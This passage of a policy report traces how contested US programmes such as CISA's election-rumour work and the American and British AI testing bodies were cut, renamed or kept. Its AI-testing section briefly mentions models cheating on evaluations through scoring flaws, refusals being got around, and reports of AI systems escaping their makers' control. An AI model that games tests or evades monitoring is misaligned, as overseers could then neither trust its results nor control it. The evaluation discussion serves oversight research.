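The documents also support part of the critics' account. *Censorship Lawsuit Against Disinformation Researchers Dismissed* (Masnick, 2026) quotes passages showing that on some tickets the researchers recommended that platforms remove Hoft's posts. So "we reported and did not decide" is accurate, but some of the reports were requests for removal. DiResta's statement that the material taken down was "almost entirely" threats, phishing and fake official accounts is hard to reconcile with the partnership's 2021 figures. By then, about half of the web addresses containing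 unfounded claims that officials were rejecting ballots had disappeared, though some authors may have deleted their own posts.

The evidence of government pressure is strongest for the Biden White House and COVID-19, and much weaker for CISA and elections. CISA did forward officials' complaints to platforms until 2022, usually with a note that it neither had nor sought the power to remove posts. The partnership did its work on the 2020 election while Trump was president and a Trump appointee ran CISA, so it cannot have been a Biden administration scheme. A private researcher's request also differs from a regulator's threat, even if the researcher is close to an agency, unless someone can show that the agency was behind the request. The plaintiffs had 18 months to look for such evidence and found none in their own cases.

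In March 2026, the Trump administration settled *Murthy*, agreeing that for ten years CISA, the surgeon general and the CDC may not threaten the main platforms with punishment to make them suppress protected speech. Senator Eric Schmitt had brought the suit as Missouri's attorney general, and his office's *Schmitt Celebrates Historic First Amendment Victory in Landmark Missouri V. Biden Case* (2026) presents the settlement as confirmation that the government had censored Americans. But the plaintiffs settled with an administration that already agreed with them, so nobody tested the accusation.

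Its terms are also modest. It protects only the plaintiffs, according to Cowboy State Daily's *Biden-Era Social Media Censorship Lawsuit Ends* (2026). The Brownstone Institute, which opposed pandemic restrictions, called its concessions "decorative". The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)* (2026) notes that officials may still give platforms information to use as they wish, and may say that a post is false. CISA could therefore resume forwarding complaints without breaking the agreement. No court has forbidden the practice, and CISA has stopped it for political reasons.

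### What closed

Officials began scaling back their response to election disinformation before Trump returned to office. Michigan Public (2024) reported that by June 2024 CISA had stopped using its website to debunk election rumours as they spread. Officials had resumed some contact with platforms, but were wary of publicly disputing a false claim unless it clearly came from abroad and threatened serious harm.

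| Body | What happened |
|---|---|
| Election Integrity Partnership | Ended after the 2022 midterms |
| Stanford Internet Observatory | Wound down from 2024; Stanford continued its research on child safety |
| Global Engagement Center (State Department) | Closed in December 2024 when its legal authority expired; its successor closed in April 2025 |
| Foreign Influence Task Force (FBI) | Disbanded in February 2025 |
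| Reporting and security network for election officials (Center for Internet Security) | Lost its federal funding in early 2025 |
| CISA | Suspended its election work for a review in early 2025 and lost about a third of its staff that year |

Stanford denied in 2024 that it was dismantling the Observatory. DiResta, who lost her job there, says the university spent millions on legal defence, then closed the Observatory because of lawsuits, subpoenas and political pressure. The researchers won in court two years later, too late to save it.

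The statute that authorized the Global Engagement Center had an expiry date. Republicans accused the center of helping to fund a group that rated conservative news sites as unreliable, and they could close it while Biden was still president by declining to renew its authority.

After closing its own office, the State Department adopted a policy that was supposed to fight censorship. A federal judge temporarily blocked the policy in July 2026. Law360's *DC Judge Stays State Dept. 'Censorship' Policy* reported the judge's view that the policy had probably targeted people unlawfully for their opinions and their work on content moderation. By then, the free-speech argument had also become a defence for the researchers.

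### Why network security fared better

CISA still warns about software flaws and helps organisations secure their networks. This work is politically easier than judging speech. Engineers of either party can check whether a server has a flaw, reporting one does not accuse a politician of lying, and election officials of both parties benefit when it is fixed. Securing a server also raises no free-speech issue, whereas the First Amendment protects most false statements about politics.

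When the Trump administration asked Congress to cut CISA's budget by $491 million for 2026, it said the agency should return to its core mission of protecting networks and stop working on misinformation.

The cuts also reached technical work. The network run by the Center for Internet Security had warned election offices about hackers and collected their reports of false posts, and it lost its federal funding for both. Across the government, the administration had cut thousands of workers responsible for secure elections, according to CBS News' *Trump zeroes in on election security*. The speech dispute cannot explain all of these losses, because the administration was shrinking most agencies in 2025. Its 2027 budget would cut another $700 million from CISA, which could mean 900 more layoffs, according to Clark and Mannix's *This cybersecurity agency is supposed to protect U.S. elections*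 (2026).

CISA offered states more help shortly before the 2026 midterms. *Renewed CISA support comes too late for midterm prep* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that some election officials said the offer came too late, though Arizona still planned to accept federal help on election day. Staff cuts had weakened working relationships and left smaller jurisdictions with fewer resources. In 2024 the agency ran a war room with state and local officials and updated reporters every few hours. For the vote on 3 November 2026 it was expected to be "largely absent", according to a *New York Times* report quoted in *CISA Retreats From Election Security Ahead of Midterms* (Political Wire, 2026). That left most of the monitoring to the states, the remaining university and civil society researchers, and the platforms, which *Flooding the Gap* (Neikrie and Keesing, 2024) had blamed for failing to contain foreign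 disinformation in 2024.

Some officials now distrust CISA because they fear Trump has compromised it, the opposite of Republicans' concern in 2020. A few months into Trump's second term, political appointees at the Department of Homeland Security asked the agency to secretly acquire a voting machine and hack it, according to Raw Story's *Officials fear cybersecurity agency meant to protect US elections compromised by Trump* (2026). Testing voting machines for flaws is ordinary security work, but Trump still maintained that the 2020 election had been stolen, and a flaw his appointees found in secret could be used to fix the machines or to discredit a result. A state official deciding whether to let CISA inspect a network now has to consider who will receive the findings.

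## Government bodies that test AI models in the United States and Britain

In November 2023 the American and British governments each announced an institute to test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. Both institutes had "AI Safety" in their names until 2025, when the governments dropped the word "safety". The American one is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). By August 2026 it had stopped publishing reports on how safely models perform, although a House committee had voted unanimously in June to establish it in law. Britain's AI Security Institute has about eight times as much money and still publishes its results.

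### How a government tests a model

An evaluation body first needs access to the model. Some models have "open weights", so anyone can download and run them without permission. The leading American companies keep the weights of their best models private. After release, a tester can use these models like any other customer, but testing one before release, or without its safeguards, requires the company's help. Testers want the version without safeguards because a model that refuses dangerous requests may still be able to fulfil them, and someone may later find a way around the refusal.

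Hacking is probably the easiest danger to test. The tester gives the model tools and a simulated company network, then records whether the model takes control of it. Biological and chemical dangers are harder to test because testers cannot let volunteers try to make a weapon. Instead, they use harmless substitutes and measure "uplift", which is how much better people perform with a model's help.

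Uplift trials need a lot of people. Suppose 30 of 100 volunteers complete a laboratory planning task with a model's help, and 20 of another 100 complete it with only the internet. The measured uplift is 10 percentage points, with a standard error of

√(0.30 × 0.70/100 + 0.20 × 0.80/100) ≈ 0.061,

or about 6 points. The true uplift could plausibly be anywhere from −2 to 22 points, so the trial has not shown that the model helps at all. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real 10-point uplift, the testers would need about 290 people in each group. CAISSI has drafted guidance on evaluating uplift and is taking public comments until 22 February 2027, according to NIST, the technical agency that houses it.

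Models can also cheat on a test by looking up the answer online or exploiting a flaw in the scoring, and their scores then overstate their ability. NIST's web page for the centre, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, features research on this problem.

The tester then writes a report. The developer usually sees it, and the public sometimes does. Neither the American nor the British body can stop a company from releasing a model, so both depend on persuasion. A private report can help a company fix a fault, but customers and legislators cannot act on it.

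### Three names for one office

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI directing NIST to write guidelines for testing it. The Commerce Department, which oversees NIST, set up the US AI Safety Institute to do much of this work. According to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, a volunteer reference page, Elizabeth Kelly was appointed the institute's first director in February 2024, and the institute received its initial budget of $10 million the following month. Congress supplied the money but passed no act creating the institute.

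One of the institute's first products was a draft guide to managing the risk that people would misuse powerful models. SIIA, a trade association of nearly 400 information companies, sent Kelly its comments on the draft that September (*Request for Comment on NIST 800-1*, SIIA, 2024). By then OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to let the institute test their models before and after release.

When Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, he revoked Biden's order but kept the institute. That June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. Republicans had made a similar accusation against people who monitored election disinformation. The accusation fits much less well against a body that tests AI models' hacking ability, because that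 testing does not require anyone to judge political speech.

The official task list shows how much of the original job survived. According to NIST, the centre still makes voluntary agreements with developers, writes guidelines, and leads unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. The 2025 change added or emphasised other work:

- assessing rival countries' models, including for hidden "backdoors" and foreign influence
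- tracking international competition in AI
- guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments"

In slides from March 2026, NIST (2026) listed five areas of focus for the centre, none of which includes the word "safety". Two concern the adoption of American AI, at home and abroad. The others are competition with China, secure deployment and protection from adversaries.

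An office that has to promote American AI has a reason to keep quiet about the technology's faults. The same conflict of interest weakened the review of gain-of-function research, because the agency that funded experiments also decided which ones were dangerous. The conflict was weaker at the original institute, so the first renaming changed the office's incentives as well as its name.

The second renaming changed much less. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", and agencies began replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human, but the government now uses the term for AI in general. NASA cites the order in an updated explainer, *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024). By 30 September NIST had changed the title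 of its main AI page, which dates from 2017, to *Super intelligence*.

The centre took its present name within about three weeks. Purdue University's *National Institute of Standards and Technology* preserves the mission statement from the CAISI period, under which the centre would be industry's main point of contact for testing and research on commercial AI systems. The current statement is identical except that "AI" has become "SI".

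### Two directors and an executive order, April to July 2026

In April 2026 the administration hired a director for the centre and fired the person within days, reportedly for having worked at Anthropic. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, mentions the firing but gives no reason. If the reports are right, the director was tainted by association with a company rather than a party. The centre tests Anthropic's models, among others, so a conflict of interest would have been a fair concern, but officials could have considered it before making the appointment.

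Chris Fall took over the same month. By early June the centre had announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before and after release, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). It had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to follow the commerce secretary's directives. A Republican administration was expanding a practice that had begun under Biden.

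That month Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a separate system for models with advanced hacking abilities. Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains the procedure:

1. National security agencies develop a classified test of a model's cyber abilities.
2. The NSA's director decides whether a model has crossed the classified threshold and is a "covered frontier model".
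3. The government asks the developer for access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

The developer's participation is voluntary. Under the order, the centre leads only unclassified evaluations, and the NSA's director decides which models are covered.

The federation objects that the same official sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because a model that is good at hacking both endangers American networks and is useful for spying on foreign ones.

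The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments. These centres do not take money from AI developers and already have secure facilities. But the ones it names work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the government. They could catch technical errors, but the results would be classified, so the public would still have to trust them.

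Fall had been in the job for about three months when the resignation became public on 20 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Collins (2026, *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned*) noted that nobody had given a reason. Arvind Raman became the centre's acting head while remaining director of NIST (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The centre still had no permanent director in November.

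### The bill to put the centre into law

No statute created the centre, so an administration can rename it or change its tasks without a vote in Congress. A bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would establish the centre in law. The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

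The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Congress had provided up to $10 million for 2026. Obernolte called the sum "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. He also withdrew an amendment to remove a cap on the number of technical experts the centre could hire. The committee's chairman, the Texas Republican Brian Babin, supported more money and promised to work on the figure.

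Every member who voted supported the bill, which is better evidence of agreement between the parties than a pair of sponsors would be. But the committee postponed the argument about money and staff. In the 2021 survey by Jacobson and colleagues, Republican state legislators were much less willing than Democrats to expand government's own expertise in AI. That division did not appear in this committee, where a Republican asked for five times as much money.

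Even with its funding authorised, the centre would still need an appropriation every year. The Office of Technology Assessment has stayed closed for lack of one.

Obernolte has also tried to include the centre in a larger deal. With Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, he drafted a framework that would write the centre into law and override many state AI laws. Overriding state laws is far more contentious than authorising a testing office, and combining the two could reduce support for the centre.

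On 23 July Obernolte introduced another bill, the FRONTIER Act. Its five original co-sponsors include Trahan and the Florida Republican Scott Franklin. The bill would require the largest developers to undergo independent audits and report serious incidents, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes the bill as a stand-alone part of a wider package, the Great American AI Act.

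Neither bill has become law. St. George (2026) reported in *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs* that AI legislation had stalled by 15 September and no vote was likely soon. Any bill not passed before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to start again in a House with a Democratic majority. The bill on the centre would also need a new text, because it proposes yet another name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

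### The unpublished framework and the missing reports

In August 2026 the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models. CBS News (2026) reported a month later that it had not released the document. Protect Democracy, a group that campaigns against authoritarian government, sued to obtain it, and the government produced 132 pages that were almost completely blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little in them beyond the names of two White House technology officials who had taken part in the discussions.

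Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, argues that Trump is secretly regulating AI while claiming to oppose regulation. "Regulating" is too strong a word if companies can refuse to take part. But outsiders cannot judge how voluntary the framework is without reading it, and a company that sells to the government may find it hard to refuse a request.

Officials have good reason to keep some of the material secret. Developers could train their models on published test questions, which would make the scores meaningless, and a detailed hacking test could help attackers. These risks don't require officials to hide who runs the tests, what a company must provide or what happens after a bad result. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that another part of NIST announced a programme on 27 July that will grade models using data kept from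 their developers. This allowed NIST to describe the programme publicly while protecting the test.

The centre's reports on models had also stopped. NIST lists an April evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model. The last assessment on the centre's page is of GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, which came out on 16 June. Both have open weights, so the centre could test them without their developers' cooperation. In August members of Congress began asking why the centre no longer published reports on the safety of certain systems. The AP story gives no explanation. By then OpenAI had also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

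Guidance still appeared despite the silence. On 7 August NIST opened its draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) for comment. Earlier in the year the centre had issued a draft on automated tests, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (NIST). In October the centre joined CISA and the NSA in publishing ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while training and testing AI agents. According to gHale's *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (2026), the practices cover agents that work on long tasks with little supervision, especially unreleased models and those with reduced safeguards.

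The incident practices came from work that the Trump administration had assigned to NIST. *AI Incident Management*, a May presentation (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), quoted the administration's AI Action Plan, which called for "prudent planning" in case AI systems failed. The centre withholds the results of its own tests but still publishes advice on how to test models and respond to failures, so its caution about publishing does not reflect a general refusal to discuss AI's dangers.

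### Staff who report to the White House

In September, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. The administration has not said how it will check whether they comply. On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", having met the heads of the largest AI companies the week before, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force.

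On 8 November AP reported that the administration had recently asked officials at the centre to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials who knew about the discussions and spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer AP's specific questions about the centre. It said Trump had formally established the task force and asked a council of scientific advisers for a report on AI's risks.

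Critics fear that political officials will alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told AP that the hope was for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" to make policy. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre attention and possibly money, which it is short of. The shortage predates Trump, as the centre's budget of $10 million a year is the same as in 2024.

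The two views are compatible, because an office can gain influence and lose independence at the same time. The new arrangement probably did not cause the centre to stop publishing test results, since it had stopped by August and AP described the White House's request as recent. If the centre starts publishing again, a report critical of a major American company would be the best evidence that the White House is not controlling the centre's findings.

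### Britain's AI Security Institute

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government launched Britain's AI Safety Institute at an international summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Labour kept the institute after winning power in July 2024. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on serious risks such as weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, and would not deal with freedom of speech.

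Britain's centre-left government dropped "safety" four months before Lutnick did, so the idea was not uniquely Republican. British ministers may have been adapting to Trump's return, since they made the change a few weeks after his inauguration. Either way, they kept the institute away from the subject that had most divided Americans over the monitoring of election disinformation.

| | American centre | British institute |
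|---|---|---|
| Founding government | Democratic | Conservative |
| Name adopted in 2025 | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | AI Security Institute |
| Annual budget | $10 million | About $80 million |
| Place in government | Commerce Department, with staff reporting informally to the White House | Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet |
| Act creating it | None | None |
| Public reports on model safety | Stopped by August 2026 | Continuing in December 2026 |

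The figure for the British budget is based on AP's estimate that the American centre receives about one-eighth as much as its British counterpart. The difference is striking because most leading AI companies are American.

Governments of both main British parties have supported the institute, but this does not show what the public thinks of it. Probably few voters have heard of it, and Parliament did not vote to create it, so there is no vote from which to calculate a party gap. A future government could close it as easily as an American president could close the centre.

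The institute also belongs to the prime minister's department, yet it has continued to publish. This casts some doubt on the American worry about White House control. But the comparison cannot show that such control is harmless, because the British institute has a formal place in government and a record of publishing, so people would easily notice if it suddenly stopped.

Publication also lets outsiders judge a result. A report that a model took control of a simulated company network, for example, is much less alarming if nobody was defending the network or if the tester gave the model a head start. Readers can take this into account only if the report describes the test.

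The British institute has a larger budget, but it still relies on companies to let it test models before release or without safeguards. NIST lists joint work by the British and American bodies, so the political difficulties in Washington have not ended their cooperation.

### Private evaluators

Companies also invite private organisations to test their models. One of the best known is METR, an American non-profit that studies how well AI agents carry out long tasks and whether they could escape human control. What METR can learn depends on the access a company gives it. With the same access as a customer, it can measure many of a model's abilities, but it learns little about unreleased models or the company's internal safeguards.

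If a company switched off its AI agents' monitoring software during training, a researcher working inside the company might find out, but an outsider using the public product could not. The company decides whom to admit, however, and one with poor safeguards could refuse. Published private evaluations may therefore make the industry look better than it is, because the companies most willing to allow close inspection are probably those with less to hide.

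The FRONTIER Act would reduce this problem by requiring independent audits of the largest developers. But if developers chose and paid their own auditors, those that needed repeat business would have a reason to be lenient. Government bodies do not depend on the companies for money, which gives them one advantage over private evaluators even when both need the same permission to access a model.

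## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Politicians of both parties jointly turned against some of the seven tools. Other tools lost their money or staff after a hostile party took power, and in the encryption dispute the government's own plan failed. The table compares the cases. For encryption, it follows the government's attempts to get access to messages, because the dispute was about those attempts.

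| Case | Sponsor | Event that set off the dispute | Party gap at the time | Created by statute? | What ended | What continued | Who could see it afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy Analysis Market | DARPA, under Bush | Senators' press conference, July 2003 | Not measured; both parties hostile | No | The market | Public forecasting without bets, from 2011 | Anyone |
| Total Information Awareness | DARPA, under Bush | Safire's column, November 2002 | Not measured; critics in both parties | No | DARPA's office and its public privacy research | Search tools, at intelligence agencies | People cleared to read a classified annex |
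| Access to encrypted messages | Administrations of both parties | Clipper chip, April 1993 | 1 point in a 2016 poll about Apple | No | Clipper; key-length limits on retail exports | Strong encryption; the FBI's demands for access | Anyone, except for Britain's secret orders |
| Oversight of gain-of-function research | Obama, Trump and Biden administrations | Paul's clash with Fauci, May 2021 | Not measured; 32 points on the origin of COVID-19 in 2023 | No | The 2024 framework | Oversight under the 2026 policy | Anyone can read the rules |
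| Office of Technology Assessment | Congress | Republican election victory, November 1994 | 84 points in the House, 59 in the Senate | Yes | The office | Fewer assessments, at GAO | Anyone |
| Monitoring of election disinformation | CISA, under Trump, and private researchers | Krebs's dismissal, November 2020 | 37 points in a 2021 poll on false information | CISA only | Most federal monitoring; two research groups | Reduced network security; monitoring by states, researchers and platforms | Mainly the people doing it |
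| Government testing of AI models | Biden administration; Sunak's government in Britain | Trump's return to office, January 2025 | None in a House committee, June 2026 | No | American reports on models' safety | Testing in both countries | Officials and developers in the US; anyone in Britain |

The party gaps are the weakest evidence in the table. Only the Office of Technology Assessment faced roll calls on its own survival. The 37- and 32-point gaps come from polls on related questions, not on the monitoring or the oversight itself. The unanimous vote on AI testing came from a single committee that had put off the argument over funding. DARPA's two programmes have no figure, so the case that they were not partisan rests on who attacked them.

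### Shared disgust, taint and party

The Policy Analysis Market is the clearest case of shared disgust. Total Information Awareness also had opponents in both parties, but taint by association explains more of what happened to it. Congress closed the office a few weeks after Poindexter's resignation took effect, but let agencies with no link to him keep some of the search tools. If legislators had objected mainly to the searching, they would have had little reason to let any agency keep the tools. However, the members who wrote the exception may have wanted the tools all along and given up only the public programme.

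Party mattered most for the Office of Technology Assessment and the monitoring of election disinformation. In both cases the partisan division outlasted the people who started it. House members still split almost entirely by party over reopening the office more than a decade after Gingrich left Congress. Many Republicans still regarded the disinformation monitors as censors long after Krebs and Jankowicz left their posts.

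Oversight of gain-of-function research is harder to classify. A Republican president's decision to discard a Democratic framework looks partisan, but he replaced it with a stricter one. Some scientists who had wanted tighter rules then distrusted the people who would enforce them. AI testing has had a tainted director and two changes of name, but no measurement has so far shown the parties divided over whether the testing should exist.

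Programs ended sooner when both parties opposed them than when only one did. The market lasted a day after the senators' press conference, and Total Information Awareness lasted about ten months after Safire's column. Republicans needed more than four years and a new president to close most of the federal monitoring of election disinformation. A body identified with one party usually has that party to defend it, so its opponents may have to win an election before they can close it. The exception is the Disinformation Governance Board, which the Biden administration paused after three weeks of mainly Republican attacks because it had decided the board was not worth the trouble.

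A political party's support also affects what happens to an institution after it closes. House members tried five times between 2004 and 2019 to reopen the assessment office or build a similar centre. There has been no comparable campaign in Congress to revive the betting market. The useful part of the market returned because researchers removed the feature that had disgusted people.

### Six explanations and the cases that contradict them

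Merit did not consistently decide these disputes. Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment even though both parties had respected its work, and the search software from Total Information Awareness survived even though nobody had shown that it could find a terrorist. Merit explains Clipper's failure better, since Clipper had a real flaw, but a voluntary scheme might have failed without one. Merit may matter more when officials decide what to rebuild. IARPA returned to crowd forecasting eight years after the scandal and ran it as a contest in accuracy.

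A dull name may keep a project out of the newspapers, but there is little sign that a new name rescues a project already in trouble. Total Information Awareness had a sinister name that helped its critics, while NIMD, a similar project with a duller name, escaped them. DARPA renamed Total Information Awareness in May 2003 but still lost the programme in September. Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment despite its dull name. The American AI institute survived its renaming in 2025, but officials changed its tasks at the same time, so its survival cannot be credited to the new name alone.

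Knowing which party founded a tool does little to predict who will attack it. A Republican Congress ended a Republican administration's data-mining programme. CISA began monitoring election rumours under a Trump appointee, and Trump's supporters became its fiercest critics. In Britain, Labour kept an AI institute that the Conservatives had created. The person the public associates with a tool during the dispute may matter more than the party that founded it, as with Poindexter and Fauci. But the assessment office had no such figure in 1995. Edward Kennedy's years as chairman were long past, and the last Republican chairman led the effort to save it.

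Mild powers offer little protection to a body whose findings make one party's leaders look wrong. The assessment office did not even make recommendations, and the disinformation monitors could not remove posts, yet both acquired a party identity. By contrast, a Republican administration adopted a near-ban on some biological research. These cases are hard to square with the finding by Jacobson and colleagues that a bill's policy tool can provoke or calm a partisan reaction, which suggests that bodies that only provide information should be safer than regulators. Findings that embarrass a party's leaders do not always endanger the body that publishes them, since GAO regularly criticises government programmes and survived the cuts of 1995.

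A lack of defenders explains the end of the betting market very well, but it explains little about the end of the assessment office, which a House majority supported. Few of the final negotiators supported the office, however, and Congress could pass laws without its reports.

The assessment office, the 2024 framework and most of the federal disinformation work ended after a change of government. But DARPA's two programmes ended under the administration that had started them, and the AI institutes in both countries have survived a change of ruling party. Elections barely affected encryption policy.

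A combination of the last two explanations fits the table best. A tool tends to survive if someone with power over its budget needs what it produces, and an election can replace people who need it with people who resent it. No American agency had been interested enough to collaborate on the betting market. Intelligence agencies wanted the search tools but had less use for software that would restrict them. Software companies and their customers needed strong encryption whoever was president. However, this account is easy to fit to past events, because anything that survived must have been useful to somebody. It is of much use only if an observer can identify that person beforehand.

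### How often agencies end anyway

Government bodies often close without any scandal. In *The Politics of Agency Termination*, Lewis (2002) followed 426 American federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and found that 251 had ended by 1997. The article gives this as 62%, but 251 of 426 is 59%, the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*.

Lewis measured the hazard rate, the chance that an agency will end in a given year if it has lasted until then. The main model covers 251 endings over 6,477 agency-years (an agency-year is one agency observed for one year), an average hazard of about 3.9% a year. At a constant hazard, half of the agencies would have ended within 18 years. The Office of Technology Assessment, which is in Lewis's data, lasted 23 years.

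| Circumstance | Effect on the yearly risk that an agency ends |
|---|---|
| President from a different party than when the agency began | About 67% higher |
| One party holds both Congress and the presidency | About twice as high |
| Full control passes from the founding party to the other | More than three times as high |
| Created by statute and not by executive action | About half |

The 67% increase applies to a low starting risk. Agencies faced a president of the other party in about 46% of the agency-years. If other factors are ignored, that implies a closure risk of about 3% a year under a president of the founding party and 5% under one from the other party. Over a four-year term, the chance of closure is roughly 11% under the first and 18% under the second, so most agencies outlive a president of the other party. A new majority in the House had no clear effect unless the presidency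 also changed hands.

Lewis assumed that each party is more likely to end agencies that began under the other. This is reasonable for hundreds of agencies but misleading for two of the bodies in the table, because it does not account for changes in a body's party identity after its creation. The assessment office began in 1972 under Richard Nixon, a Republican. By Lewis's assumption, the unfriendly president in 1995 was Bill Clinton, a Democrat, but Republicans in Congress closed the office. CISA began in 2018, when Republicans held the presidency and both chambers. The assumption implies that it was in the greatest danger in 2021, when Democrats held all three, but it lost about a third of its staff in 2025, after Republicans had returned to power.

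In 1995 the assessment office also had two advantages that lower the risk of closure, a statutory basis and divided government. Its closure does not contradict the study's averages, because agencies at lower risk are still sometimes closed. But most of the tools in the table fall outside the study, because Lewis left out programmes, advisory bodies and offices too small to appear in the government's official manual. Small offices may well close more often than the agencies in the study.

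### What the work lost when it moved

In 1995 Republicans set out to close three scientific agencies in the Interior Department. They eliminated the Bureau of Mines along with most of its work. They also abolished the National Biological Service, but most of its staff and functions went to the third agency, the US Geological Survey, which survived. Lewis nevertheless counts both abolished agencies as terminated.

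Counts of dead agencies depend heavily on what counts as an ending. Libgober (2020) asks whether an agency has ceased to exist if its former staff do the same work under a new legal body. Under Lewis's rule, an agency has ended if it disappears with all its functions, or if its name, location and functions all change. By that standard, the American AI institute is still the same agency under its third name. Such counts also do not measure the quality of the surviving work.

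If Harris's sources are right, the agencies took over Total Information Awareness's search tools after the program lost its public name, but later dropped its privacy research and the logs meant to record abuse. These safeguards protected people outside the agencies, who had no say in the new budget. Technology assessment stayed public when it moved to GAO, but Congress got far fewer studies and lost the evenly split board that had overseen them.

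Of these technologies, forecasting lost the least when it moved. IARPA dropped the bets but still pooled forecasts from many people, and one team kept the combinatorial method. IARPA also had years to redesign the work, whereas Congress moved the data-mining tools in the same law that closed their office.

Two of the institutions survived but lost part of their function. CISA is still open but no longer corrects election rumours or passes complaints to platforms. The American AI centre still tests models but had stopped publishing reports on their safety by August 2026. A statute would not necessarily have prevented this. CISA has one, which protected the agency but not the disputed work. The law that created the assessment office still exists three decades after the office closed. Lewis's finding that statutory agencies are half as likely to end is therefore more reassuring about an agency's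 survival than about any particular part of its work.

### Missile defence and smart guns

Missile defence has had a party identity since Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative in 1983, and it has never lacked money for long. Gallagher (2019) writes in *Congress and Missile Defense* that professed support for it became "a litmus test of Republican identity". In 1987 the Senate voted 58–38 along party lines to ban tests that would violate the traditional reading of a treaty with the Soviet Union, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Votes to Limit Testing of ‘Star Wars’ System*. Congress gave the programme an average of 26% less than presidents requested for the fiscal years 1986 to 1993, but did not end it. By 1999 two-thirds of voting House Democrats and all but one Republican supported a law making national missile defence official policy, a gap of 34 points between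 the parties based on figures in ProPublica's *House Vote 144*. In 2025 Donald Trump launched a far larger programme, later called Golden Dome, and Republicans gave it nearly $25 billion in a wider bill that passed the House 218–214 along party lines, as AIP reports. Its future is less certain since Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, and The Straits Times' *Trump’s US$1.5 trillion defence budget request set to be blocked by Democrats* (2026) lists it among the projects at risk.

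A technology can survive acquiring a party identity. Republicans often had the power to protect missile defence, and Democrats feared looking weak if they opposed it. Gallagher says some Democrats backed the 1999 law mainly to spare Clinton from having to veto a stronger one. Observers disagree about how much real agreement lay behind such votes. World Politics Review's *Appearance of Partisan Tensions Masks Broad Agreement on Missile Defense* argued that many of the fundamental questions had become uncontroversial, while Gallagher called the calm a truce that could break down. Events since 2025 support Gallagher's view. House Democrats tried to halt Golden Dome's funding until the Pentagon could show that its goals were feasible, according to MeriTalk's *Democrats Fail to Halt Golden Dome Funding*. But Gallagher also thought Republicans were unlikely to increase spending substantially even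 if they controlled Congress and the White House, and they have since increased it substantially.

Missile defence kept its funding but lost much of its outside scrutiny. After 2001 the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, exempted the programme from some of the usual reporting. Its managers no longer had to set performance goals or timetables, and they could classify whether a test had included decoys. Golden Dome's deputy director says its command system passed its tests "with flying colors", but DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) found few details of the tests. Senators who decide military spending support Golden Dome but have asked for an independent estimate of its cost. The Congressional Budget Office put the cost at $1.2 trillion over 20 years, and the programme's director put it at $185 billion.

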